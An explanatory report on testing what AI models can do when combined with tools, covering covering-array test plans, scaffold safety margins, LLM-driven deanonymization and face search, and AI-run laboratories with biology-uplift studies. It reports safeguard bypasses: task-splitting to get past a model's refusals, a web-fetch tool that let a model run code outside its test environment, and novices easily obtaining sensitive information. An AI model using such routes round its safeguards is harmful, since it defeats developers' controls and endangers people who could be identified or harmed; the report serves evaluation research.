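Software engineers have long had the same problem, because a program may fail only when two particular settings coincide. Their answer is a covering array, a short list of test runs in which every combination of any two settings (or any three) appears somewhere. If each of the twenty tools is either on or off, eight runs are enough for all pairs. Leave every tool off in run 1, and then switch each tool on in four of the other seven runs, using a different four for each tool. There are 35 ways to choose four runs from seven, so there are enough choices for twenty tools. Now take any two tools:

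- Both are off in run 1.
- Both are on in at least one run, because four plus four is more than seven.
- Each is on without the other in at least one run, because the two sets of four are different.

Every pair therefore appears in all four possible states. Known constructions cover all the triples in 18 runs.

Richard Kuhn and others at NIST, the US standards institute, did much to make this method practical. They studied fault reports from real software and found that most failures took only one or two settings to trigger. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures come from interactions among a few factors.

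The assumption is less safe for joint capabilities. The students' smart-glasses system used four components, and a test plan that guarantees only that every pair or triple is covered might never switch on all four together. But unlike changing a software setting, adding a tool usually leaves a system able to do everything it could do before, which helps the tester. If this were always true, one run with all twenty tools on would cover every smaller set. Twenty more runs, each with one tool removed, would then show which tools a result depended on, unless two of them could substitute for each other.

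Adding tools can make a model worse at a task, because a model with twenty tools may choose the wrong one. It makes sense to start with every tool on, then use the eight-run plan to look for abilities that appear only when some tools are missing.

Knowing what to look for is harder. An engineer will notice a crash in any test, but a capability appears only when someone sets a task that needs it. With 50 tasks, the eight-run plan becomes 400 runs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) adds that such methods ignore the statistical behaviour of AI and that testers have no clear point at which to stop. If a combined system succeeds at a dangerous task once in ten attempts on average, a tester needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. Repeating each of the 400 runs 29 times brings the total to 11,600.

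This is a lot of work but not an unreasonable amount, since Starace, an independent researcher, completed 5,907 runs for the study of scaffolds. The number of combinations is therefore a weaker reason not to test than it seems, at least when a computer can set the tasks and score the answers. It is a much stronger reason when each run needs a laboratory or a human volunteer.

Researchers have also applied combinatorial testing to neurons, the small units that make up a model's network. One method, DeepCT, tracks which combinations of neurons the tests have activated. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) warns that this may require a great deal of computation for large models. *M³-Test* (2026) reports that later research found higher neuron coverage does not always expose more defects. Such methods would also reveal little about which outside tools a model could use.

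Any plan also covers only the factors that somebody has listed. *M³-Test*, a paper on models that answer questions about pictures, notes that the guarantee depends on how the tester divides up the factors. For example, the tester could treat web access as one factor, or treat reading pages, filling in forms and downloading files as three.

Anthropic found an unlisted factor during internal testing as it prepared to run Humanity's Last Exam. It had given a model a tool for fetching web pages. If the tool accepted any address the model generated, the model could send code to public web services, which would run it outside the closed test environment and let it make unrestricted web requests. Anthropic responded by limiting the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results. The unlisted factor was a set of public websites, which few testers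 would think to include in a list of the model's tools. Internal testing did find the problem, though, so developers can sometimes discover combinations that nobody planned to test.

There are some combinations that no single developer can test. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that a pair of models succeeded at a misuse task in 43% of cases, although neither exceeded about 3% alone. Combining the models added about 40 percentage points, which a developer who tested only one of them would have missed.

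Models are also used in scaffolds made by other companies. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that proprietary models did best in their own developers' scaffolds, but that GLM-4.6, an open model, improved by 10.6% in one made by Anthropic. The comparison used only ten scenarios, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it does show that a developer can't cover the likely combinations by testing its model only with its own products.

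### Safety margins and when to test again

A developer has to allow for what its tests missed and for what other people will add later. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available enhancements and treating the result as a lower bound. They also suggest a safety buffer, which means applying protective measures at a capability level below the dangerous one. Their example is a rule Anthropic used in 2023, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts and considered the threshold reached once the model had passed half the tasks.

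It is better to set a separate margin for each test, based on how much different scaffolds have changed its score, than to use one margin for all. A developer testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort in the standard scaffold would have needed a margin of 80 points to allow for the other scaffold. A margin that size would stop the release of almost any useful model. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, 6 points would have been enough. Finding a strong scaffold before release also leaves less to guess. According to Starace, the testing organisation METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and much less on the rest. A well-funded attacker could easily spend longer.

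Safeguards can hide part of what a system can do. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical work on a computer's command line, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Fable's stricter safeguards probably explain most of the difference. A tester who wants to know what would happen if the safeguards failed should use the version with fewer safeguards.

The right margin also depends on whether the developer can correct a mistake. Davidson and colleagues note that developers may need a smaller margin if they monitor how customers use a model and can block dangerous enhancements. Developers of open-weight models can do neither, so they need a larger margin from the start.

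A margin is of little use if nobody knows where the threshold is. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi agrees with Anthropic that its latest model had not crossed the company's second biology threshold, but complains that it is unclear what higher number would have. Without a stated number, outsiders can't tell whether the company left any margin, and the company can more easily decide after each modest improvement that the new result is still acceptable.

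Developers have an obvious reason to retest when they release a new model, but a combined system can also change while its model stays the same. The evidence above suggests that developers should retest when they add a tool or give an existing one a new permission, such as letting a page-fetching tool accept any address. They should also retest after changing what the system remembers, since such a change was enough to raise GPT-6 Astra's best score by 37 points. Another reason to retest is that someone outside the company has published a better scaffold, because others can then easily copy it.

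Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive. A developer could instead keep a small set of tasks that are slightly too hard for the current system and run them automatically after each change. A clear improvement would trigger the full set of tests. The small set still needs enough tasks to be informative, because with 15, a difference of two or three could easily be luck. However, integrators make many of these changes, and the model's developer may never hear of them.

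### How long a capability can go unnoticed

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, use a mathematical model to study how late tests may be. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10, and AI systems move up by one unit with each step of progress. The tests have a detection rate r(u) at each level u, and the tester's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. If the threshold is y* and systems have now reached y, the probability that the tests have missed the crossing is

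P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

If the detection rate is a constant k, the chance of missing the danger is exp(−k(y − y*)). This chance falls as systems move further past the threshold, because more tests could have detected the danger.

In the illustration, the threshold is 5 and one tester has four times the detection rate of the other. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published figures. By the time systems reach level 10, the probability that the weaker tester has missed the crossing is e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 0.08. When it does detect the crossing, it is 1.5 steps late on average, compared with 0.5 for the stronger tester.

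Now suppose that few tests exist for the highest levels, so both rates fall to 0.1 above level 6. The weaker tester's probability of missing the crossing rises to e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 0.41. The stronger tester's is still only about 0.09, because its good tests between levels 5 and 6 will probably detect the crossing. But if the threshold is at 8, both testers have only the sparse tests, and each has a probability of about 0.82 of missing the crossing. Bova and colleagues conclude that testers should divide their effort between the current frontier and more severe dangers that no system has yet reached.

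The numbers are illustrative, and the steps are units of progress rather than months, so the model can't measure how late today's tests are. It also assumes that danger lies on one scale and that tests never raise a false alarm. It is most useful for showing how much depends on having good tests just above the threshold.

Combined systems are likely to do worse than the model predicts. In the model, danger increases when a new AI system arrives, and testing keeps pace with each step. In practice, an integrator can add a tool on any day. If a developer tests every six months and the new tool arrives at a random time, the resulting capability will exist for an average of three months before the next tests begin. More frequent testing would shorten that delay, but the detection rate for a combination that no test covers would still be zero.

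## Identifying people by joining vision, language and search

The face search engine behind I-XRAY is itself a combination of parts that engineers had already used separately for other jobs.

### How face search works

One part is a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers. In a common training method, engineers show the network three pictures at a time: two of one person, *a* and *p*, and one of somebody else, *n*. They adjust the network *f* until, for nearly all such triples,

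‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + m < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖².

The lists of numbers for two pictures of the same person end up closer together than those for pictures of different people, by at least a margin *m*. No single number has an obvious meaning, such as the width of the nose, but the distance between two lists is a good guide to whether the pictures show the same person. This also works for people who were not in the training pictures, so an operator can add a new face without retraining.

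Another part of a face search engine is a crawler, a program that follows links across the web and downloads the pages and pictures it finds. The engine converts each face in those pictures into a list of numbers and stores the list with the address of the page. When a customer uploads a photograph, the engine converts that face in the same way, finds the closest stored lists, and returns the page addresses stored with them.

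Search companies had run crawlers since the 1990s, and statisticians had used nearest-neighbour methods since the 1950s. Google researchers published the training method above in 2015, in a system called FaceNet that used 128 numbers for each face. Facebook had long used face recognition to tag people in photographs. It held more than a billion face templates when it closed that system in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate*. Clearview AI and PimEyes, which both began in 2017, could therefore combine existing technology with a very large index of people who had not agreed to be in it. Clearview later had to defend that decision in court.

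False matches also become more likely as the index grows. Suppose the network confuses two different people once in a million comparisons. A search of the 353,234 college faces that Acquisti and colleagues collected would then produce a false match about one time in three. A search of a billion faces would produce about a thousand false matches. The operator can require a closer match, but will then miss some people whose photographs are poor. Another option is to check the candidates against other information, as the language model did in I-XRAY.

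### Naming the owners of pseudonymous accounts

Engineers can also turn text into lists of numbers. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can name the people behind pseudonymous accounts. To be able to check the results, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person.

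The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and it declined to guess about nearly all the others. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90% (226 of 251). Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent named 25% to 52% of people, with precision between 72% and 90%.

People who link a forum account to their CV make little effort to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, even after editing. They expect the agent to find fewer people in real use, but they think its precision should not drop, because a well-calibrated attacker with less evidence should decline to answer rather than guess wrongly. That is plausible, but for ethical reasons they did not test it on truly pseudonymous forum accounts.

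Lermen and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews that discussed their past research. It named 11 people, and Lermen and colleagues judged 9 of them correct but could not confirm this. That is 27% of the 33, far below 67%, even though scientists are fairly easy to trace because they publish papers about their work. An earlier researcher, Li, had identified 6 of 24 scientists from the same set of interviews by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks to get around the model's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues did not use this workaround.

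### What each part contributed

The agent experiment can't show how much of the work the language model did. The agent used a commercial search engine, whose own software may have done much of the matching. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a separate pipeline that they could take apart. It started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users, in four steps:

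1. **Extract.** A language model condenses each account's posts into a short biography.
2. **Search.** Another model turns each biography into a list of numbers, and a nearest-neighbour search picks the 100 closest accounts, much as a face search engine would.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model chooses the best of the 100 or rejects them all. A stronger one, GPT-5.2, then compares the chosen pair closely.
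4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the attacker discards any match below a threshold. A higher threshold raises precision but lowers recall, the share of true matches that the system finds.

The comparison method was adapted from a well-known one that researchers had used to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The adapted version compared people on 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gave more weight to rare ones.

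| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Semantic search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and model reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, these figures amount to about 1, 43 and 445 people out of 987. The people and the candidate accounts stayed the same, so the increase from 4.4% to 45.1% must come from the added reasoning. Reasoning doubled recall at 90% precision but raised it tenfold at 99%, so it mattered most for telling the right person from someone very similar. For example, two engineers from the same city and employer may have almost identical biographies, but a careful reader can notice that only one has mentioned a daughter.

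The reasoning step also depends on the search. Matching every LinkedIn profile against every account would take about 88 million comparisons, and the search reduces this to fewer than 100,000. Neither step alone would have produced this result at a reasonable price.

Memorization could explain some of the success, because Hacker News posts are probably in the models' training data. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high increased recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%.

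The 0.1% is less informative because the Netflix method was designed for tables of ratings and was likely to do badly on unstructured biographical text. "Semantic search alone" doesn't measure older technology either, since a language model wrote the biographies. A fairer comparison used Reddit users who discussed films in more than one community, and gave both methods the same list of extracted film reviews. At 99% precision, recall rose from 0% to only 2.8%. The result depended heavily on how much people had written. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

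In all these matching tests, every person had an account to find. Real attackers often search for people who aren't there, and any name they get for such a person is wrong. Let π be the share of searches that have a true match. Let t be the share of those that the system matches correctly, and w the share that it matches to the wrong person. Let f be the share of searches without a match for which it names somebody anyway. Then

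precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f).

If t is 50%, w is zero and f is 1%, precision is 100% when everyone has a match, but 34% when only one person in a hundred has one.

Lermen and colleagues tested this on Reddit accounts, splitting each account's comments into an earlier and a later period. They report that if only one search in 10,000 had a match, their system would still find about 9% of true matches at 90% precision. This estimate is much less certain than it sounds, because it requires the system to name someone wrongly in only about one in a million searches without a match, and they tested only about 5,000 people without a match. The estimate therefore rests on the system wrongly naming none of those 5,000 at a strict enough threshold. If the true error rate were one in 5,000, there would still be a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no errors in the test. At that error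 rate, with one search in 10,000 having a match, only about 4% of the system's answers would be right.

### Where a photograph was taken

A photograph can reveal where someone lives even if it shows no face. Older systems located a picture by comparing it with a huge reference collection or sorting it into one of a fixed set of regions. *GeoShield* (2025) explains that both approaches needed more data than was usually practical to collect. General-purpose models that accept pictures can often locate a photograph without either approach, using clues such as shop signs, the side of the road the cars are on, and the style of the roofs. *GeoShield* describes this skill as unexpected because nobody had explicitly trained the models for it.

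There is less evidence about accuracy with photographs than with text. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of o3, an OpenAI model, on 50 private selfies from the internet. The model was significantly more accurate than people without special training. The more important comparison for the argument is with skilled hobbyists and investigative journalists, who locate photographs regularly and well.

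Working out where a photo was taken is also weak evidence about capabilities that come from combining models with tools. In ChatGPT, o3 could zoom in on parts of a picture and search the web while it reasoned, so its success does not show how much the tools added. If most of the skill is in the model, testing the model alone could have revealed it, but only if someone had thought to do so.

Researchers are working on defences. *GeoShield* makes small changes to a picture's pixels to mislead the model, and *GeoCloak* (2026) alters peripheral clues in a way designed to preserve the picture's meaning. Neither protects copies of a photograph that other people have already saved.

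### Face recognition in Meta's glasses

After I-XRAY, Meta built much of a similar system, called NameTag. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) relays a New York Times report, based partly on an internal document from May 2025, that Meta planned to offer NameTag first to attendees of a conference for the blind. The company was considering letting the glasses recognize people the wearer knew on its platforms, and perhaps also strangers with public Instagram accounts. It reportedly did not intend to let wearers look up just anyone.

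On 4 June 2026, the magazine WIRED reported that the code was already in the phone app that accompanies the glasses. Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) says that people had downloaded the app more than 50 million times and that the main components had been in it since January. One model detected faces, another cropped them, and a third turned each into numbers for comparison with faces stored on the phone. The feature was switched off for customers. The digital-rights group EFF examined the app, confirmed WIRED's finding, and reported that the app used 2,048 numbers for each face. A researcher connected a phone to a computer, added a face by hand, and found that the glasses then detected that person.

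Meta removed nearly all of this the next day. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* reports that a few fragments remained, including a menu label and an inactive link meant to open a recognised person's profile. Meta spokesman Andy Stone had at first declined to explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist", and later called it "purely exploratory". Meta also said it was not building a central face database. It did not say whether it had planned the removal before WIRED's story. Meta had still not launched the feature by December, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*.

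Stone's first answer is hard to reconcile with code that worked once somebody supplied a face. The point about a central database matters more, because the same software can be a memory aid or a way to name strangers, depending on whose faces it can search. It recognises friends when it searches a few dozen faces that the wearer has saved, but it would come close to I-XRAY if it could search every public Instagram account. Biometric Update also reports that Meta licensed face recognition from another company, ROC, for internal work on the glasses, and that the licence allows up to 10 million faces. No wearer knows that many people, though the limit is weak evidence of what Meta meant to build.

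Meta could withdraw NameTag with one update because it controlled the whole product, as Google did in 2011. It may be harder to stop outsiders from adding face recognition to glasses that lack it. Google forbids apps on its new glasses from identifying faces, but Biometric Update's *Google’s AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* found no documented control in the operating system that would stop an app with camera permission from doing so.

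### Face matching by police

Governments already have large collections of face photos linked to names. Officers from the US immigration agency ICE and the border agency CBP use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and compare their faces with federal records. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the databases behind the app contain more than 1.2 billion face images.

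Less is known about how widely such apps have spread among local police. CBP introduced a version for local officers, Mobile Identify, in autumn 2025. By 5 December, it had disappeared from Google's app store, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The campaign group Just Futures Law (2026) could not establish which police departments, if any, were using it. 404 Media has since obtained an internal document describing a plan that could give a face-matching app to more than a thousand local agencies.

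Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes how the app would work. A local officer with delegated immigration powers takes a photograph, and the app compares it with more than 250 million government records. The app then displays either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for getting more information from the agency. The government keeps every new photograph for 15 years, including those of US citizens and of people whose photographs match no record. Officers don't have to give notice or ask for consent.

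A search of 250 million records would produce about 250 false matches at the one-in-a-million error rate used above, so the app needs a far stricter threshold. Someone who is not in the records can only get a wrong match or none. An I-XRAY user could read the web pages and notice that they described somebody else, but the officer at first gets only an instruction or a code. A mistake can also lead to an arrest. Just Futures Law cites a 404 Media report that ICE's app misidentified one woman twice.

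These apps use phone cameras and face-matching software that anyone can buy, but unlike I-XRAY, they also need records that only the government has. Rules on who may search those records could therefore be effective if the government were willing to adopt them.

### Whether only the cost has changed

Skilled investigators could identify people from scattered clues long before language models existed, and Lermen and colleagues largely agree. They write that their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the main change is in cost. Their estimate that the work would take a person hours is reasonable, but they did not test it by timing investigators on the same profiles. On this evidence, combining the tools has greatly increased an existing capability rather than created a new one.

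An account is safe in practice when finding its owner would cost more than anyone expects to gain, so a fall in cost can still remove that protection. Suppose a support forum has 10,000 pseudonymous members. If an investigator charges $50 an hour and needs four hours for each member, naming them all would cost $2 million, which hardly anyone would pay. At $1 to $4 per member, the agent could attempt all of them for $10,000 to $40,000. Even if it named only a tenth correctly, the attacker would have 1,000 correct names for at most $40 each.

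Low cost also lets an attacker search everybody before choosing a target, whereas someone who hires an investigator has to choose first. A blackmailer could use a cheap agent to identify everyone on a forum and then pick the members with the most to lose. This would expose people who were previously protected because nobody had a reason to investigate them.

American law has recognised this kind of protection since at least 1989, when the Supreme Court held that the FBI could withhold a person's compiled criminal record even though much of the information was already public in courthouses around the country. The court called this protection "practical obscurity", and Lermen and colleagues use the same phrase for what pseudonymous users have lost.

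As with I-XRAY, automation matters less to a stalker interested in only one person. But the agent still supplies some of an investigator's skill, which the stalker may lack.

Protecting oneself has not become correspondingly easier, since a user who wants to remove ten years of revealing comments still has to find and delete them. Companies that provide models could watch for misuse, but Lermen and colleagues doubt this would work well because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. They suggest that websites restrict bulk exports and limit how quickly anyone can collect user data. A patient investigator could get around such limits, but they would still help, because making mass identification difficult again would restore much of the old protection.

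### Benefits and the size of the index

Three US senators who criticised Meta's plans accepted that face recognition may offer real benefits to blind and visually impaired users (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology*, 2026). A blind person who wants to know which colleague has entered the room needs an index of colleagues, who can be asked for permission, rather than a database of strangers.

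Searches for missing people can also use a limited index. Police could compare a photograph from the family with pictures of unidentified patients in hospitals or children in shelters, without searching the faces of everyone online. The strongest argument for a large index is that it might find someone the smaller one missed. But it would also let an abusive relative find someone who had left on purpose, unless a person checked each request and asked the missing adult before sharing their address.

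Organisations can also use text matching to protect people. Lermen and colleagues suggest running an agent on a dataset before publishing it, to see whether the agent can identify anyone. At the price they paid for each Hacker News profile, checking all 125 of Anthropic's interviews would have cost no more than $500.

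## Joining language models to laboratory software and instruments

A language model joined to laboratory software and instruments can help people make something new, such as a medicine or, in the worst case, a weapon, whereas face search and text matching find existing information.

### From a drug-discovery program to Coscientist

The best-known early warning came from drug-discovery software that did not use a language model. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at a small American company whose software normally avoided toxic molecules when proposing new drugs. The company's scientists made it look for toxic ones instead. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The company made none of them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids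 making them as weapons.

The ratings were only predictions, and the people running the software were specialists. A non-specialist would have had to learn to operate it, judge its suggestions, and find a way to make one of them. A language model might help with all three steps.

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko et al., 2023) describes Coscientist, a system that joined GPT-4 to web search, instrument manuals, a place to run code, and laboratory robots. When a chemist asked for an experiment in plain English, the system looked up the chemistry, worked out the quantities and wrote the robot's instructions, although people still moved the sample plates by hand. Drug companies had used such robots for decades, but someone had to program them for each job.

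R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* describes AutoLabs, one of several systems that followed. Developed at a US government laboratory, AutoLabs turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a robotic workstation and checks them for errors before the machine starts. In tests on five experiments, the final version's instructions loaded every time for four and had occasional trouble loading for the fifth. The robot physically completed only two of the five.

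### What AI-run laboratories achieved in 2026

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, where robots run experiments that customers order over the internet. They wanted a cheaper way to produce proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed a batch of recipes, the robots tried them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to plan the next batch. OpenAI reports that the system tested more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026), the cost per gram was 40% below the previous best, and the yield rose 27%.

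These are useful savings, but they don't show how much the language model contributed. Automated laboratories used ordinary optimisation programs to choose their next experiments before language models could do it. Such a program might have done nearly as well with the same robots and 36,000 attempts.

AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a better example of a language model coordinating equipment. Several AI agents share the work of reading papers, choosing materials, planning the steps, writing code for the machines and analysing the results (中村, 2026, *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*). The developers used a common format to describe what each machine can do, so that the agents could schedule more than 20 kinds of instrument. In a study published in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, the system wrote digital data into DNA, stored it, and read it back without error, using 11,382 machine operations.

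If a single failed operation could have ruined that experiment, each operation would have needed to work more than 99.99% of the time to give the experiment a 50% chance of success. AutoDNA did not have to be that reliable because it could check its progress and adjust. People still refilled supplies and maintained the machines.

In other systems, the language model operates specialised software. TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio* reports that Anthropic's models designed proteins to attach to 15 biological targets, an early step in developing some drugs. The models chose where the proteins should attach, ran the design programs and improved the results over repeated rounds. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, and the models succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets.

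At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, the language model had a smaller role. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* reports that a logic program used about 60,000 recorded facts and new measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses about a harmless, much-studied microbe. The language model then helped design the experiments and translated them into machine instructions. Chalmers chose this arrangement because language models make unsupported claims, which are more serious when software controls equipment.

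Joining these parts is also getting easier. Laboratory machines from different makers usually can't communicate, so specialists spend weeks or months connecting them. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a common format meant to cut this to hours or minutes for any device with a programmable interface. The format works with models from any company, and although only selected partners have it so far, Anthropic plans to make it open source. If the time savings also appear outside Anthropic's own projects, they support the premise that joining takes little work, at least for someone who already owns the machines.

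Eric Kauderer-Abrams, head of life sciences at Anthropic, which now has its own biology laboratory, said that automating laboratory work with AI was in its "very early innings" (The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026)). Fast experiments can produce doubtful results. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a 2023 paper that reported dozens of new materials from an automated laboratory called A-Lab. The paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

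### Why a language model might replace some expertise

Suppose a biologist wants to redesign an enzyme so that it works in cold water. Several free programs could help, but the biologist has to choose the right one, install it, convert the data into the right format, type commands, and interpret the scores it produces. The next program may need those scores in another format. Many skilled bench biologists can't do this, and many programmers who can don't know enough biology to notice an implausible answer.

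Most of these steps consist of reading documentation and writing short pieces of code, which language models do well. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, points out that a model can matter just by reducing the expertise people need to use what already exists, even if it doesn't advance biology. The brief also warns that agents may let experts design things that would otherwise be impractical.

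### Tests of agents with biological tools

Several groups tested these abilities in 2026. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested whether seven agents could choose suitable programs for a range of jobs. Many scored close to 80% when the question described what the program had to do, but all did worse when they had to work this out from a realistic research scenario. The agents could also operate the two programs RAND gave them, but few did so consistently, and many failures came from mishandled data.

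Adding more biological detail to the request did not reliably help the agents, which suggests that they lacked more than biological knowledge. Lee and colleagues conclude that even a knowledgeable user may find it hard to predict what information an agent needs.

RAND's *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested the early stages of using a tool. It divided a whole dual-use design project into one planning task and eight execution steps, and gave 15 models ten attempts at each. Seven models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task. Only Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps.

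Gemini would be unlikely to get through all eight steps in one go. It succeeded every time on four of them, and on 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of attempts at the others. Multiplying these rates, as Cai and colleagues suggest, gives about a 3% chance of completing all eight. The real chance may be lower, because the test supplied correct answers to earlier steps, whereas in practice the model would have to work from its own. But a user who could recognise a bad answer and try again would have a much better chance, so the user's own judgement still matters a lot.

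Eleven experts attempted three of the nine tasks without AI. Their average scores, out of 1, were:

| Task | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running the design software | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing among the results | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The experts did at least as well as these models at running the software but worse at planning and judgement, the reverse of what one might have expected. However, the experts had only an hour to write a plan, and a rubric that rewards completeness favours a model that can write a long answer in seconds.

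*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which included a laboratory robot, compared eight models with biologists who spent a total of 175 hours on three tasks. Every model beat the median expert on every task. However, the experts' average scores were only 20% to 33%, and some of their mistakes were in programming rather than biology. The models did best where they could follow published methods and worst on a task that had none.

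The most useful part of *ABC-Bench* was a test in a real laboratory, where OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the code for a robot to carry out a routine procedure. A human assistant gave the model the supplier's instructions, photographs of the robot's deck and the positions of the materials. If the code did not run, the assistant pasted in the error message and asked for a correction. All three experiments worked. The success rate was higher than in the computer simulation, probably because the model did not always check its work in the simulation, while the real robot could not start until the code was right.

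None of these tests shows how much the tools add to the model. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It gave 15 models 30 hazardous design tasks, first without tools and then with six specialised programs that the models could consult over up to four rounds. The score compares each model's choices with existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make anything dangerous. A score of 0 means the choices were no riskier than the average measured option, and 1 means they were one standard deviation riskier. The pooled score rose from 0.359 without tools to 0.475 with repeated tool use, though two models scored slightly lower with the tools.

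Wang and colleagues call this a significant amplification of risk, which seems too strong. Without tools, 21.4% of the models' choices were among the riskiest tenth of measured options, compared with about 10% expected by chance. With tools, the share rose to 23.5%. By that measure, the models already had most of the ability without tools.

Some of the improvement may also have come from the chance to reconsider. Wang and colleagues tried giving the models extra rounds without tools, but the results were too noisy to separate this effect from that of the tools. They didn't test the specialised programs without a language model, so it isn't possible to calculate the joint gain, which compares the combination with the better of its parts. However, they ran the models with little reasoning effort, so the results may understate what a determined user could achieve.

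Refusals make all these results harder to interpret. The companies' safeguards clearly stopped some models from helping, and in *ABC-Bench* three of the eight refused the most sensitive task every time. But the tests don't measure what those models would do without their safeguards. In ABLE, the open-weight models were more willing to help but did worse on most tasks than the two best closed models. Safeguards can also be built into the biological software, but *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found them ineffective against today's agents.

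### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

A high score for an agent does not show that a person with little training could use the agent to get something done. Two studies of whether novices can do this had very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of difficult problems to solve on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions with and without language models in turn. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Most did one longer task, either with language models or with the internet alone.

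Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. Most participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Language models working alone often did even better than novices using them. The study shows that people without training can now get expert-level answers to hard questions, but some of them may have done little more than pass on the model's answers. It can't show whether they could act on those answers.

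*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research group Active Site, which tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, the group recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no other instruction, so they had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work themselves.

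The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks that together modelled a dual-use workflow. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four (P = 0.759).

With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The same test would have given a P value below 0.05 only if about 13 people in the language-model group had finished, two and a half times the rate in the other group. There were also signs that the models helped. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with language models than without them, and on one of the core tasks people with language models succeeded about six days sooner. An analysis added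 after the trial estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

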